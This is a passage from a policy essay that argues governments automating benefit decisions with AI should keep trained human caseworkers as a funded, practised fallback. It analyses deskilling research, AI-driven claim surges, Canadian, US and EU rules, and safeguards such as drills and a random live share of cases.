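The difference between cutting staff before a system is proven and cutting them after it succeeds is also smaller than it seems, because officials may think they have proof when they don't. Before Phoenix launched, the head of the department received information about it only from the three executives running it. An outside review concluded that the system was ready, even though it also found that the project lacked detailed and tested contingency plans. The reviewers interviewed only people who worked on the project, and the executives had approved the list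 of interviewees.

Better figures would not necessarily solve this problem. The Government of Canada says that its payroll was 98.8 per cent accurate on average in each two-week pay period in early 2026. If 1.2 per cent of employees had an error each time, and the errors fell at random, the share with at least one error in a year of 26 pay periods would be

1 − 0.988²⁶ ≈ 27 per cent

This is close to what auditors found for 2024–25, when 29 per cent of employees had an error in their basic pay or acting pay (extra pay for temporarily doing a more senior job). The two figures cover different periods and may count errors differently, but they could reflect much the same level of service. A budget official who saw only the 98.8 per cent figure might conclude that the pay advisers had little left to correct.

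The department's figures also understated how long employees waited for their pay. According to the Auditor General, they included the time its advisers spent on a transaction but left out the time spent waiting for other departments to send or correct documents. The hypothetical benefits agency could make the same mistake and cut its standby team because its figures showed an improvement that claimants had not experienced.

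Canada's experience has led to better safeguards against launching a system that doesn't work, but they would do little to protect staff once a system works. Parallel pay runs end when the results match. PIPSC, a union, wants the government to keep its pay and computer experts until replacement systems "demonstrate sustained stability". If Dayforce pays everyone correctly for several years, the government could let those experts go and still meet the union's demand.

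## Whether a standby team could still do the work

Suppose the benefits agency fills all 100 posts on its standby team and spends the full $10 million a year. The team could still be unable to take over when the AI fails, because people lose skills they don't use.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an essay about industrial control systems. Engineers automate the routine parts of a job and leave a person to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Stepping in is harder than the old job because something has already gone wrong and the person no longer gets daily practice. She gets even less practice as the machine becomes more reliable. Bainbridge concluded that the systems that need human intervention least often may need the most spending on operator training. After ten uneventful years, however, a budget official will probably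 conclude that they need the least.

Her argument applies more to some failures of a benefits system than to others. If a data centre loses power, most of the waiting claims are ordinary, and a caseworker has time to look up a rule or ask a colleague. If someone has corrupted the earnings data, the caseworker has to work out which entries in a file to trust, and may never have done that before. Caseworkers' knowledge also goes out of date. A caseworker who last decided a claim six years ago may still remember how to apply the rules from that time, but the legislature has since replaced them.

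An agency can give work back to its staff with a single order, but Heydari (2026) points out in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* that this does not immediately restore the skill they need to do it. The amount of skill they would have lost is much harder to estimate.

### Doctors, pilots and accountants

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches a patient's bowel for growths that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, comparing the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, according to *Augmentation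 or erosion?*, a 2026 review. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI. It also warns that the study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients or the season could explain the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six most experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other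 patients when their unassisted results fell, and suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI.

The trial was too small to rule out a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent for the experienced doctors, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

Neither study closely resembles a standby team, because all of these doctors kept doing colonoscopies themselves, whereas the benefits agency's AI decides the claims. If three months of help from AI can make an experienced doctor less observant, six years without handling a claim could do far more damage to a caseworker's skills. But searching a moving image depends on close attention, which may decline faster than knowledge of how to assess a claim.

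Airline pilots have left most of their flying to autopilots for decades. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites simulator research by Casner and Schooler in which pilots still handled the controls well, but 38 per cent failed basic tests of situational awareness, the ability to keep track of what is happening to the aircraft. The evidence on handling is mixed, because the paper also cites Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), who concluded that automation erodes pilots' fine motor skills. Casework needs judgement rather than motor skills, so the failures of awareness are more worrying for a benefits agency. These pilots also still flew by hand for 5 to 15 minutes on each flight, which is more practice than an idle caseworker gets.

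Accounting is closer to casework, because accountants also apply written rules to files. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied a firm that automated part of its accounting and then withdrew the software. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) cites their work in arguing that such an organisation may lack skilled staff, unwritten practical knowledge, and confidence in its own judgement. The study covers only one firm, and such evidence is scarce. Amazon dropped an AI hiring tool that marked down women's applications, but Frimpong notes that no independent account shows how three years with the tool had affected its recruiters' judgement.

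Some members of a standby team would never have learned to do the work without AI. If 8 per cent of the 100 caseworkers leave each year and the agency replaces them, 39 of the team will be new six years after AI takes over the claims. Heydari describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which students who practised with GPT-4 did better while they had it, but worse without it than students who had never used it. Park and colleagues put that gap at 17 per cent. A version that tutored the students instead of simply giving them answers removed most of the gap. Recruits who learn casework from an AI that drafts every decision may struggle without it, as the students who were simply given answers did.

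### Two attempts to predict the loss

Two papers from 2026 offer mathematical models of how people or institutions lose ability when they delegate to AI. Park and colleagues describe a person's skill, H, as a number between 0 and 1, and do the same for D, the share of her work that she leaves to AI. Her skill changes over time according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The term before the minus sign represents learning. She learns faster when she does more of the work herself and has some skill to build on, and more slowly as she nears mastery. The term after it represents forgetting, which speeds up as she delegates more. The constants α and β set the rates of learning and forgetting, and ε is a small number that lets someone with no skill begin to learn. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when their colleagues delegate.

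In simulations with an AI whose ability is 0.9 on the same scale, typical skill settles at 0.159. It settles at 0.305 if people must do a fifth of their tasks without AI, and at 0.528 if they must do two fifths. Park and colleagues claim in their introduction that a fifth is enough to preserve most human capability, but their own result is less than a third. Skill also falls steeply once the AI's ability passes about 0.85. They acknowledge that this threshold follows from their equations and that no one has observed it.

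They also claim that lost skill is practically gone for good. By their calculation, someone who starts with no skill and stops using AI altogether needs about 2,000 units of time to reach half of full skill. Their own equation gives a much shorter time, because learning speeds up as skill returns. With their values of α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the answer is

ln(0.51 ÷ 0.005) ÷ (0.05 × 1.01) ≈ 92

Elsewhere the paper gives a recovery time of 78, but the unit is unclear because the paper measures time in sessions, weeks and months in different places. The recovery time would be under two years if the unit is weeks, but more than six years if it is months.

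Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models an institution instead of a person. Its capacity, C, is its ability to contest and change what AI systems recommend. Each year,

C next year = C this year × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U)

where D is the share of decisions that the institution leaves to AI, and U is 1 if its capacity goes unused that year and 0 if it doesn't. Nothing in this equation can raise C. Sahoo reports that capacity passes a point of no return at every rate tested, after anything from 8 to 50 years, but a formula that only allows decline could hardly give another result.

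The evidence for the yearly rates is also thin. One source Sahoo cites for loss through disuse is titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". Sahoo checks the model against historical US federal budgets, in which spending on what Sahoo counts as prevention fell by 39 per cent between 2007 and 2024. Lower spending does not show whether the staff could still do their jobs.

The table applies both papers' rates to a caseworker who decides no claims. The yearly rates come from Sahoo and describe institutions, so using them for one person is questionable.

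| Rate of loss | Skill left after one year | Skill left after six years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% a month, from pilots | 98% | 87% |
| 5% a year, slowest institutional rate | 95% | 74% |
| 17% a year, main institutional rate | 83% | 33% |
| 30% a year, fastest institutional rate | 70% | 12% |
| 2% a week, from the Polish doctors | 35% | 0.2% |

After six years she might have most of her skill or almost none of it. The top row treats a test that 38 per cent of pilots failed as if every pilot had lost 38 per cent of his skill. The bottom row extrapolates a three-month result to six years. An agency couldn't use either model to find out whether its own team could still decide claims, so it would have to watch the team decide some.

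Sahoo's account of how institutions lose capacity is more convincing than the numbers. In it, each crisis draws analysts away from long-term work, until those who could do it leave. Something similar could happen to standby caseworkers who spend most of the year answering phones. When many callers are waiting, their manager will be tempted to cancel the day set aside for practising claims.

### More claims, and longer ones

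Even a team that keeps all its skill could be too small, because AI also helps the public make claims. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) checked 2,288 services in 12 countries and found 84 surges in demand that officials or credible outsiders attributed to AI. Officials themselves attributed 58 of these to AI. They stress that their method cannot prove that AI caused the surges or show how common such surges are, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. The strain on services has been moderate so far.

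Requests became longer or more complex in 90 per cent of the cases and more numerous in 60 per cent. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025. Some letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages.

Longer claims would hurt a standby team as much as extra ones. If the benefits agency's load doubled to 4 million cases a year and each claim also took half as long again, its 100 caseworkers could decide 133,000 a year instead of 200,000. If lack of practice then halved their speed, they could decide only

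100 × 2,000 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 67,000

or 1.7 per cent of the load. The accounts would still show 100 caseworkers and $10 million, exactly as they did when the team could handle a tenth of the work. It would have become a nominal fallback without anyone cutting it. Few people would have a reason to find this out, since a manager who ran a realistic exercise might have to report that her own team had failed.

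In a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues found, governments responded to the surge with their own AI tools, although most of these tools handled only one step of the work. Using AI is by far the cheapest response for the benefits agency, but each surge it handles this way leaves more claimants dependent on the AI.

An office can leave decisions to its staff even when AI adds to their workload. The EU ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, has had a surge of AI-driven complaints. Her office has looked at using AI to summarise long documents but not to take decisions, according to Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman*. This keeps its staff in practice at making decisions, but the office may need more of them if complaints keep rising.

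A failure of the agency's AI could change how many messages the agency receives. Claimants whose payments are late might have their own AI agents write to the agency every day. If the same outage disabled those agents, the agency would receive fewer messages, but some people who rely on AI to apply would be unable to do so.

### What a switch-off plan must decide

Suppose the AI stops for three months when the load is 4 million cases a year, so 1 million cases arrive. Suppose 600,000 of these are renewals, 150,000 are new claims, and 250,000 are other matters such as fraud checks and changes of address. Of the new claimants, 40,000 have no other income. At the old pace, the standby team can decide 50,000 claims in those three months.

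To repeat the last payment for each renewal, the agency needs a copy of the payment list that it can open without the AI, a way to send the list to the bank, and an official with the legal power to order payments without new decisions. This would work well in a power cut. It would work less well if the agency had switched the AI off for misreading the rule on housing costs, because by repeating last month's payments it would keep underpaying every tenant with a lodger. If an intruder might have altered the list, the agency would need an older copy that it trusted.

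Fraud checks, the recovery of old debts and reviews that might reduce an award can usually wait three months. Michigan managed without fully automated fraud findings after it stopped them. But the law may set deadlines for some decisions, and Schmitz and colleagues list such duties among the limits on a government's choices during a surge. The plan therefore has to say in advance which deadlines the agency may miss and who can authorise this.

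The team should start with the 40,000 new claimants who have no other income, but someone has to find them among the 150,000. At two minutes per application, sorting would take 5,000 hours, which would occupy 11 caseworkers working 35 hours a week for the whole three months. A box on the form for people with no other income would be quicker, but it would stop identifying them once claimants' AI agents started ticking it for everyone.

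The agency could also discourage applications, for example by closing its website and making people apply in person. Governments added obstacles of some kind in 14 of the 84 cases. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work and say officials can introduce them quickly. But the people the standby team most needs to reach are the poor and vulnerable, and Schmitz and colleagues warn that these measures particularly deter them.

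Switching off a faulty AI also creates extra work. If it had wrongly decided 60,000 claims before anyone noticed, the team would need more than three and a half months at the old pace to redo those alone. The Dutch tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm to look for benefit fraud, wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Frimpong reports that in 2021, after the authority had stopped using the algorithm, the government had compensated fewer than half of the victims it recognised. A faulty AI's errors may also stay in the files, recorded as facts, and a caseworker who trusts the file will repeat them.

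### When part of the work is enough

Defenders of the team could reply that 100 people would not need to do everything the AI does. A partial fallback is valuable if it can do the urgent work and the rest can wait or continue automatically, just as a hospital's emergency generator is useful even if it powers only essential equipment.

In this example, the standby team could just about do the work. With 11 caseworkers sorting applications, the other 89 could decide 44,500 claims in three months, enough for all 40,000 people with no other income. They could work 10% slower and still decide all 40,000 claims. But if claims took 50% longer and the caseworkers worked at half their old speed, all 100 could decide only about 16,700, even if someone else did the sorting. More than 23,000 people would then have neither an income nor a decision. The break-even failure rate would also rise.

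A small team is also more useful if the AI is coming back. The AI can clear the waiting cases quickly when it returns, so the caseworkers only have to help the most desperate claimants until then. If ministers have switched the system off because they no longer trust it, they may not have a replacement for a year or more. The team would make it easier for them to switch it off, since the poorest new claimants would still get paid. But work that could wait three months can't wait indefinitely, and the repeated payments would differ more and more from what people were owed.

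In a long failure, the 100 caseworkers might do more good by teaching. If each experienced person could train four recruits in six months, and the recruits could then do the same, the agency would have 500 caseworkers after six months and 2,500 after a year, more than the 2,000 it would need for 4 million cases at the old pace. This is optimistic, since Canada hired hundreds of people to repair its payroll and many pay advisers still said that they lacked training. Teaching would also leave the caseworkers less time for urgent claims. Still, the agency could start rebuilding its workforce this way, provided the original 100 had not forgotten how to decide a claim.

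## What would keep a fallback funded and usable

A standby team is easy to cut, because few people see it or have a reason to defend it. Even if its funding is safe, caseworkers who stop deciding claims lose the skill.

Any safeguard can be judged by whether it makes the team's value visible in years when the AI works, protects the team's funding, gives someone with influence a reason to defend the team, and keeps the caseworkers' skills in use. A safeguard can meet one of these tests and still be useless. For example, Congress passed a law in 2018 requiring a backup to GPS but provided no money for it.

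### What present rules require

Canada has come closest to requiring a fallback. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments that use software to make, or help make, decisions about people. Under the version in force until June 2025, departments had to have recovery strategies and business continuity plans for their higher-impact systems "should the automated decision system be unavailable".

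The clause went beyond oversight by requiring a department to plan for losing the system. But the department could comply by planning to restart the software or switch to a second AI, and no one had to test the plan. The clause also covered only unavailable systems, whereas Phoenix kept running while it paid people the wrong amounts.

An earlier version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making called for "contingency plans and backup systems", according to a summary by the law firm Osler, *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. In 2022 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed matching the wording to its security policy, and the next version did not mention backup systems. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) then proposed deleting the clause to "avoid redundancy" with that policy. Its draft of the new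 wording, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), leaves the clause out.

A duty that officials can propose to remove as a duplicate has no strong defender, even though these officials were probably just tidying up. Departments would still have had to plan for disruptions under the general policy, and the clause may have survived. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The new clause numbers cited in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, guidance from that October, leave room for three clauses between those on gender analysis and legal advice. The old text also had three there, but the proposal had only two.

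M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), requires US federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it, train its operators and, where appropriate, offer people a human review and an appeal. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it largely determines who gets or keeps a federal benefit.

Agencies must also give high-impact AI "an appropriate fail-safe", but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". A program that freezes suspicious payments might qualify as a fail-safe, and it needs no caseworkers. If a high-impact use doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" it, but the practices don't require it to keep staff who could then do the work.

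An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Neglecting the fallback would make a waiver much easier to justify, because an agency that had dismissed its caseworkers could not switch off its AI without stopping payments. Review and disclosure requirements offer some protection against this. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days of granting it, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

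Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Providers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, and bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Stopping a benefits system is usually less safe than stopping a factory robot, because claimants don't get paid while it is stopped. Article 15 mentions backup plans as a technical measure that providers may choose, but it doesn't require anyone to keep staff.

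The American and European rules require oversight and a way to stop the AI, while Canada's continuity clause requires a plan for when the AI is unavailable. None requires a government to keep people who can do the work.

These rules don't provide any funding either. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, warns that American agencies now have to build more of their own safeguards, and that agencies short of money may struggle to do so. Some of these agencies use the tools that most affect people on low incomes. Such an agency could neglect its fallback even if no official decided to.

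### Duties that start later

The EU has delayed even its oversight duties. Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 16 June, less than seven weeks before that date, Parliament adopted its position on an act to postpone them (Council of the European Union, 2026). The act entered into force on 27 July and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

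The EU had a reasonable excuse for the delay, because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. But if a duty to keep standby caseworkers started 16 months late, an agency could dismiss them in the meantime and then lack the people it needed to comply. A law protecting a fallback should therefore take effect before the agency automates, or at least stop it from cutting staff until the duty begins.

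### A legal minimum and an inspector

A legislature could set a minimum fallback by statute and appoint an inspector to check it. The law should specify the work the agency must be able to do, rather than the posts it must fill, as the two-pilot rule for airliners does. For example, it could require the agency to be able to decide every new claim from a person with no other income within three months of losing the AI, without using any system that depends on the AI. The agency could then choose whether to meet that requirement by employing more caseworkers or by designing a better form.

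An inspector could test the fallback by arriving without notice, picking some old applications and asking the caseworkers to decide them from the original documents. Auditors often arrive too late to run such a test. Canada's Auditor General found that nobody had tested the contingency plan for the Phoenix pay system, but reported this only after the system had launched.

In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the advocacy group AIGS Canada asks for mandatory safety cases and scenario planning, with safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. An inspector could reject one that did not explain who would do the work if the AI stopped.

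The treasury would oppose a legal minimum because it would prevent a possible saving, and ministers would oppose it because they would rather decide for themselves. If they couldn't block the law, they could weaken it with phrases such as "when practicable", or define urgent claims so narrowly that 10 caseworkers would be enough. They could also cut the inspector's budget. Five inspectors at $100,000 each would cost $500,000 a year, and the inspectors would have even fewer public supporters than the standby team.

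An inspector would at least give the fallback team a defender whose job depended on the duty. She should report to the legislature, since an inspector who worked for the minister would find it hard to object to the minister's budget cuts. She could show that the team was too small, but she couldn't make anyone fund a bigger one.

### Putting the cost in the AI contract

An agency can most easily fund a $10 million-a-year standby team when it first buys the AI. Replacing all 1,000 caseworkers would save $96 million a year, and the team would take only about a tenth of that. Five years later, the government will have spent the savings on other things, and officials will see the same $10 million as 71 per cent of the cost of deciding claims.

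A government could therefore include the fallback in the price of the AI. The agency would pay $7 a case instead of $2, and the extra $5 would go into a fund for caseworkers, their systems and their exercises. The $7 would still be 86 per cent less than the old $50. Owners of American nuclear plants do something similar. While a plant is still earning, they set aside money to dismantle it, usually in a trust they can't use for anything else.

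The supplier should not hold the fund or employ the team. If it did, its bankruptcy could take away the AI and the fallback together.

Suppliers would dislike a charge that makes their product look three and a half times as expensive, but it wouldn't disadvantage any of them if every bidder had to include it. Treasuries tend to object to earmarked money because they can't move it to something more urgent. That objection would be reasonable if hospitals were short of staff while the fund had money to spare.

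An agency could avoid the charge by buying AI as part of its ordinary office software, without a separate AI contract. It could also accept a second AI as the fallback. The money would be safe only until the contract ended. If the price of AI had fallen to 50 cents a case by then, the fallback charge would be ten times that, and the agency would want to renegotiate.

M-25-21 already requires the impact assessment for high-impact AI to include direct costs and expected savings. OMB could make the cost of a fallback harder to hide by requiring agencies to include that too. An agency then couldn't claim the full $96 million in savings if keeping the fallback would reduce them to $86 million.

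Contracts can also protect a government against losing its supplier. Under Canada's old directive, departments with proprietary licences had to obtain and keep every released version of the software they used for decisions. A department might be able to keep using an old copy if the supplier went bankrupt. But many AI suppliers run their models on their own computers and don't give customers a copy.

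The agency's contract could also make the supplier pay for every claim left undecided during a failure, which would give the supplier a reason to want a good standby team. At $1,000 each, 500,000 undecided claims would cost the supplier $500 million, or 125 times its yearly income from the agency, so no sensible supplier would sign without a low limit on what it could owe.

### Switching the AI off on purpose

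The agency could test its fallback by switching the AI off for a week. About 38,000 cases would arrive, and 100 caseworkers could decide about 3,800 of them at the old pace. The AI would clear the rest once it was switched back on. The agency would publish how many cases the team decided, how long they took and how many it got wrong.

A drill much smaller than 3,800 claims would show little about caseworkers' accuracy. If they decided only 100 claims, they would make about three errors at their old rate of 3 per cent and about five if the rate had risen to 5 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance. With 3,800 claims, they would make about 114 errors at the old rate and about 190 at the higher one.

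Published drills would let people see the team's work before a disaster. Gilens and colleagues found that people favour politicians who spend on prevention when they know about the spending, and a minister could tell them about a successful drill.

A failed drill would also give a minister's opponents something to use against her, so ministers would resist drills, especially before an election. Claimants would object if a drill made them wait an extra week. Security officials might worry that the results would show attackers how little the agency can do without its AI. The agency could address that concern by publishing the results but not the technical weaknesses.

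Managers could replace a drill with a meeting about what people would do. They could also make the drill easier by choosing a quiet week, borrowing retired experts or letting the team rehearse, so the inspector should choose the week. The agency should cut the connection to the AI instead of telling staff not to use it, because otherwise nobody may notice that the claimants' files open only through the AI's interface. Some files should contain false earnings, so that the drill tests what happens when the AI is running but has bad data.

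A week of casework each year gives each caseworker about 38 claims, which is enough to measure her skill but probably not to preserve it. Drills don't protect the budget either, because a treasury official could quote a bad result as proof that the team wasn't worth $10 million.

### Making the AI's authority lapse

A pilot normally may not carry passengers without having made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A legislature could set a similar condition for an AI system that decides claims. The system's authority would lapse after one year unless the agency had passed a drill with the system switched off.

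This would give powerful people a reason to defend the team. If the treasury cut $10 million from the caseworkers' funding, it would put an $86 million saving at risk. The supplier might lobby for more caseworkers, since it would lose its contract if they failed.

The threat to take away an agency's AI would not be credible. If the team failed its drill, the agency would have just shown that it could not handle urgent claims without AI. Enforcing the law would then leave claimants unpaid, and no minister would want to defend that to them as a protection. The legislature would extend the deadline, as Congress did when it renewed the surveillance powers known as Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. An agency that expected an extension would have little reason to prepare.

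Smaller penalties would be more believable. After a failed drill, the law could bar the agency from giving the AI new kinds of decisions and require it to hire 50 more caseworkers. The hiring would cost the treasury $5 million a year, but neither measure would stop anyone's payments. Ministers would press for an easier drill, so the inspector should also set the pass mark.

### Leaving a tenth of the cases to people

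A live share is a fixed portion of ordinary cases that people keep handling without AI. If the benefits agency gave its 100 caseworkers a random tenth of its cases, they would decide 200,000 a year. The AI would decide the other 1.8 million, so its bill would fall by $0.4 million. The net cost of the team would be

$10 million − (200,000 × $2) = $9.6 million

compared with $10 million for an idle team. If the caseworkers would otherwise have been answering telephones, the agency would also have to pay someone else to do that.

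The practice is worth much more than the $0.4 million. If an idle team's skills faded so much that it prevented only a quarter of the harm from a three-month failure, the team would break even at an 8 per cent yearly chance of failure. A practised team that prevented half the harm would break even at 3.84 per cent (9.6/250).

The caseworkers should do all their casework by hand. If the agency instead spread the same 200,000 cases across 1,000 employees who did a tenth of their work by hand and used AI for the rest, it might preserve very little fallback capacity, since doing even a fifth of tasks by hand was not enough in Park and colleagues' simulations.

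Having caseworkers handle a share of live claims also keeps the parallel system working. If nobody updates the old claims software after benefit rates change, the caseworkers will notice that morning. If the AI system failed, they would put aside routine renewals and take the urgent claims, using software and log-ins that had worked the day before.

The agency would choose the cases at random, as Engstrom and Ho propose, so it could compare the two groups of claimants. If 1 per cent of cases involve a tenant with a lodger, the caseworkers would decide about 2,000 of them a year. If the caseworkers awarded these tenants an average of $30 a month more than the AI did, someone could investigate and might find that the AI had misread the rule on housing costs.

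The treasury would point out that each case costs $50 when a caseworker decides it and $2 when the AI does. This comparison is fair only if the agency would otherwise dismiss the caseworkers. If it would keep them on standby, it would pay them either way. The AI's supplier may not want a permanent test of its product. Managers would also dislike seeing their agency's errors rise from 20,000 a year with AI deciding everything to 24,000 with the live share, of which 18,000 would be in the AI's cases and 6,000 in the caseworkers'.

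Managers could avoid some of this by giving the team only simple renewals, letting caseworkers start from the AI's summary, or reducing the share by one percentage point a year until it reached zero after ten years. To prevent this, the law should fix the share, the inspector should control the random selection, and the team's software should have no link to the AI until the caseworker has recorded her decision.

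### Whether it is fair to the claimants

The extra 4,000 errors would affect claimants. A claimant could lose her rent money because the agency gave her case to a tired caseworker for practice, when the AI would probably have got it right. She would also wait longer. A government that knowingly did this would need a better reason than keeping its staff busy.

It could say that all claimants benefit from keeping people who can take over, and that a random draw shares the burden fairly. Someone with one decision a year would have a 65 per cent chance of landing in the live share at least once in ten years. But that doesn't help a person who loses her home the first time she is drawn. Asking for volunteers would avoid the objection, but volunteers would differ from other claimants, which would make the comparison with the AI less reliable.

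A better answer is to let the AI check the caseworkers. The AI would also decide each live-share case, but the caseworker would record her answer before seeing the AI's. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the caseworkers', the two would disagree in about 7,900 of the 200,000 cases. The caseworker would be wrong in about 5,900 of these and the AI in about 1,900. A second caseworker would settle each disagreement, and these reviews would occupy about four of the 100 people.

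If the second caseworker always sided with the AI, she would be right about 75 per cent of the time, and live-share claimants would face 2,000 errors, the same number as under AI alone. If she were right 90 per cent of the time, about 850 errors would remain, and live-share claimants would get more accurate decisions than everyone else.

The second caseworker may not do that well. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI that outperformed them tended to do worse than the AI alone. Errors in the two decisions may also be related, for example because both rely on the same false record. But the agency could measure how well she does in a sample of cases and tell her to side with the AI if she wasn't helping. The extra AI decisions would cost $0.4 million, which cancels the saving and brings the net cost back to $10 million. That seems a reasonable price to avoid using claimants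 for practice.

The delay is harder to remove. The agency could pay the AI's award immediately and correct it later, but it would stop practising paying people without AI. It could limit the delay by requiring a decision within, say, two weeks and making a provisional payment to anyone who waited longer.

Claimants with unusual cases, such as pensions from two countries, would do better with a person because the AI gets most of these cases wrong. The agency should give all 2,000 such cases a year to caseworkers, even if it never needs a fallback. It would need at least one full-time caseworker for this, and probably more because the cases are difficult.

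### Which safeguards work together

The table compares the safeguards for the benefits agency, assuming that officials don't evade them.

| Safeguard | Makes the value visible | Protects the money | Gives someone a reason to defend it | Keeps skills in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight rules alone | No | No | No | Hardly |
| Legal minimum with an inspector | Partly | Partly | Yes, the inspector | No |
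| Cost in the AI contract | When the agency buys the AI | Until the contract ends | Hardly | No |
| Published drills | Yes | No | Partly | A little |
| Authority that lapses | Partly | Only if people believe the threat | Yes, the treasury and supplier | A little |
| Live share | Yes, if the agency publishes the comparison | Partly, because the team does daily work | Partly | Yes |

If a government would accept only one of these safeguards, it should choose the live share, because no other keeps the caseworkers in practice. The live share also makes them harder to cut, since the agency would have to move 200,000 cases a year to the AI rather than close an idle office. But that move would cost only $0.4 million, so the live share needs legal protection.

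A stronger combination would fix the live share by statute and have an inspector control the selection of cases and run an unannounced drill every year. The inspector would publish the results, and a failed drill would automatically increase the live share. The agency would put the money in a fund from the day it bought the AI. This combination would at least partly pass all four tests, but the money would remain the weakest point because the legislature could later empty the fund or repeal the statute.

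### Where a full fallback is unrealistic

Even this combination would protect only a tenth of the benefits agency's normal capacity. A full fallback would need all 1,000 caseworkers, which would wipe out the savings from AI. The same is true of most functions that handle millions of cases, so a government that wants the savings has to decide which cases can wait.

For some work, people are too slow to serve as a fallback, however well funded they are. OMB gives the example of an AI-enabled safety mechanism that must act immediately and can't practicably wait for human approval. Blocking a cyberattack or balancing an electricity grid from second to second may be similar. In these cases a government needs simpler automatic controls that don't depend on the AI, and people who know how to run a reduced service with them. For example, a network operator might disconnect all but essential users.

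Governments will never have had enough staff to perform some other functions by hand. A tax office might use AI to examine every return in detail, where its officials used to examine 1 per cent. If the AI failed, the office could go back to examining 1 per cent for a few months, so it would need to keep only those officials rather than enough people to replace the AI.

A full fallback is most realistic where a few people make important decisions. Suppose AI took over the work of a 20-person office that licenses nuclear reactors. The government could keep all 20 for $2 million a year, at $100,000 each, and have them decide some applications before seeing the AI's answer.
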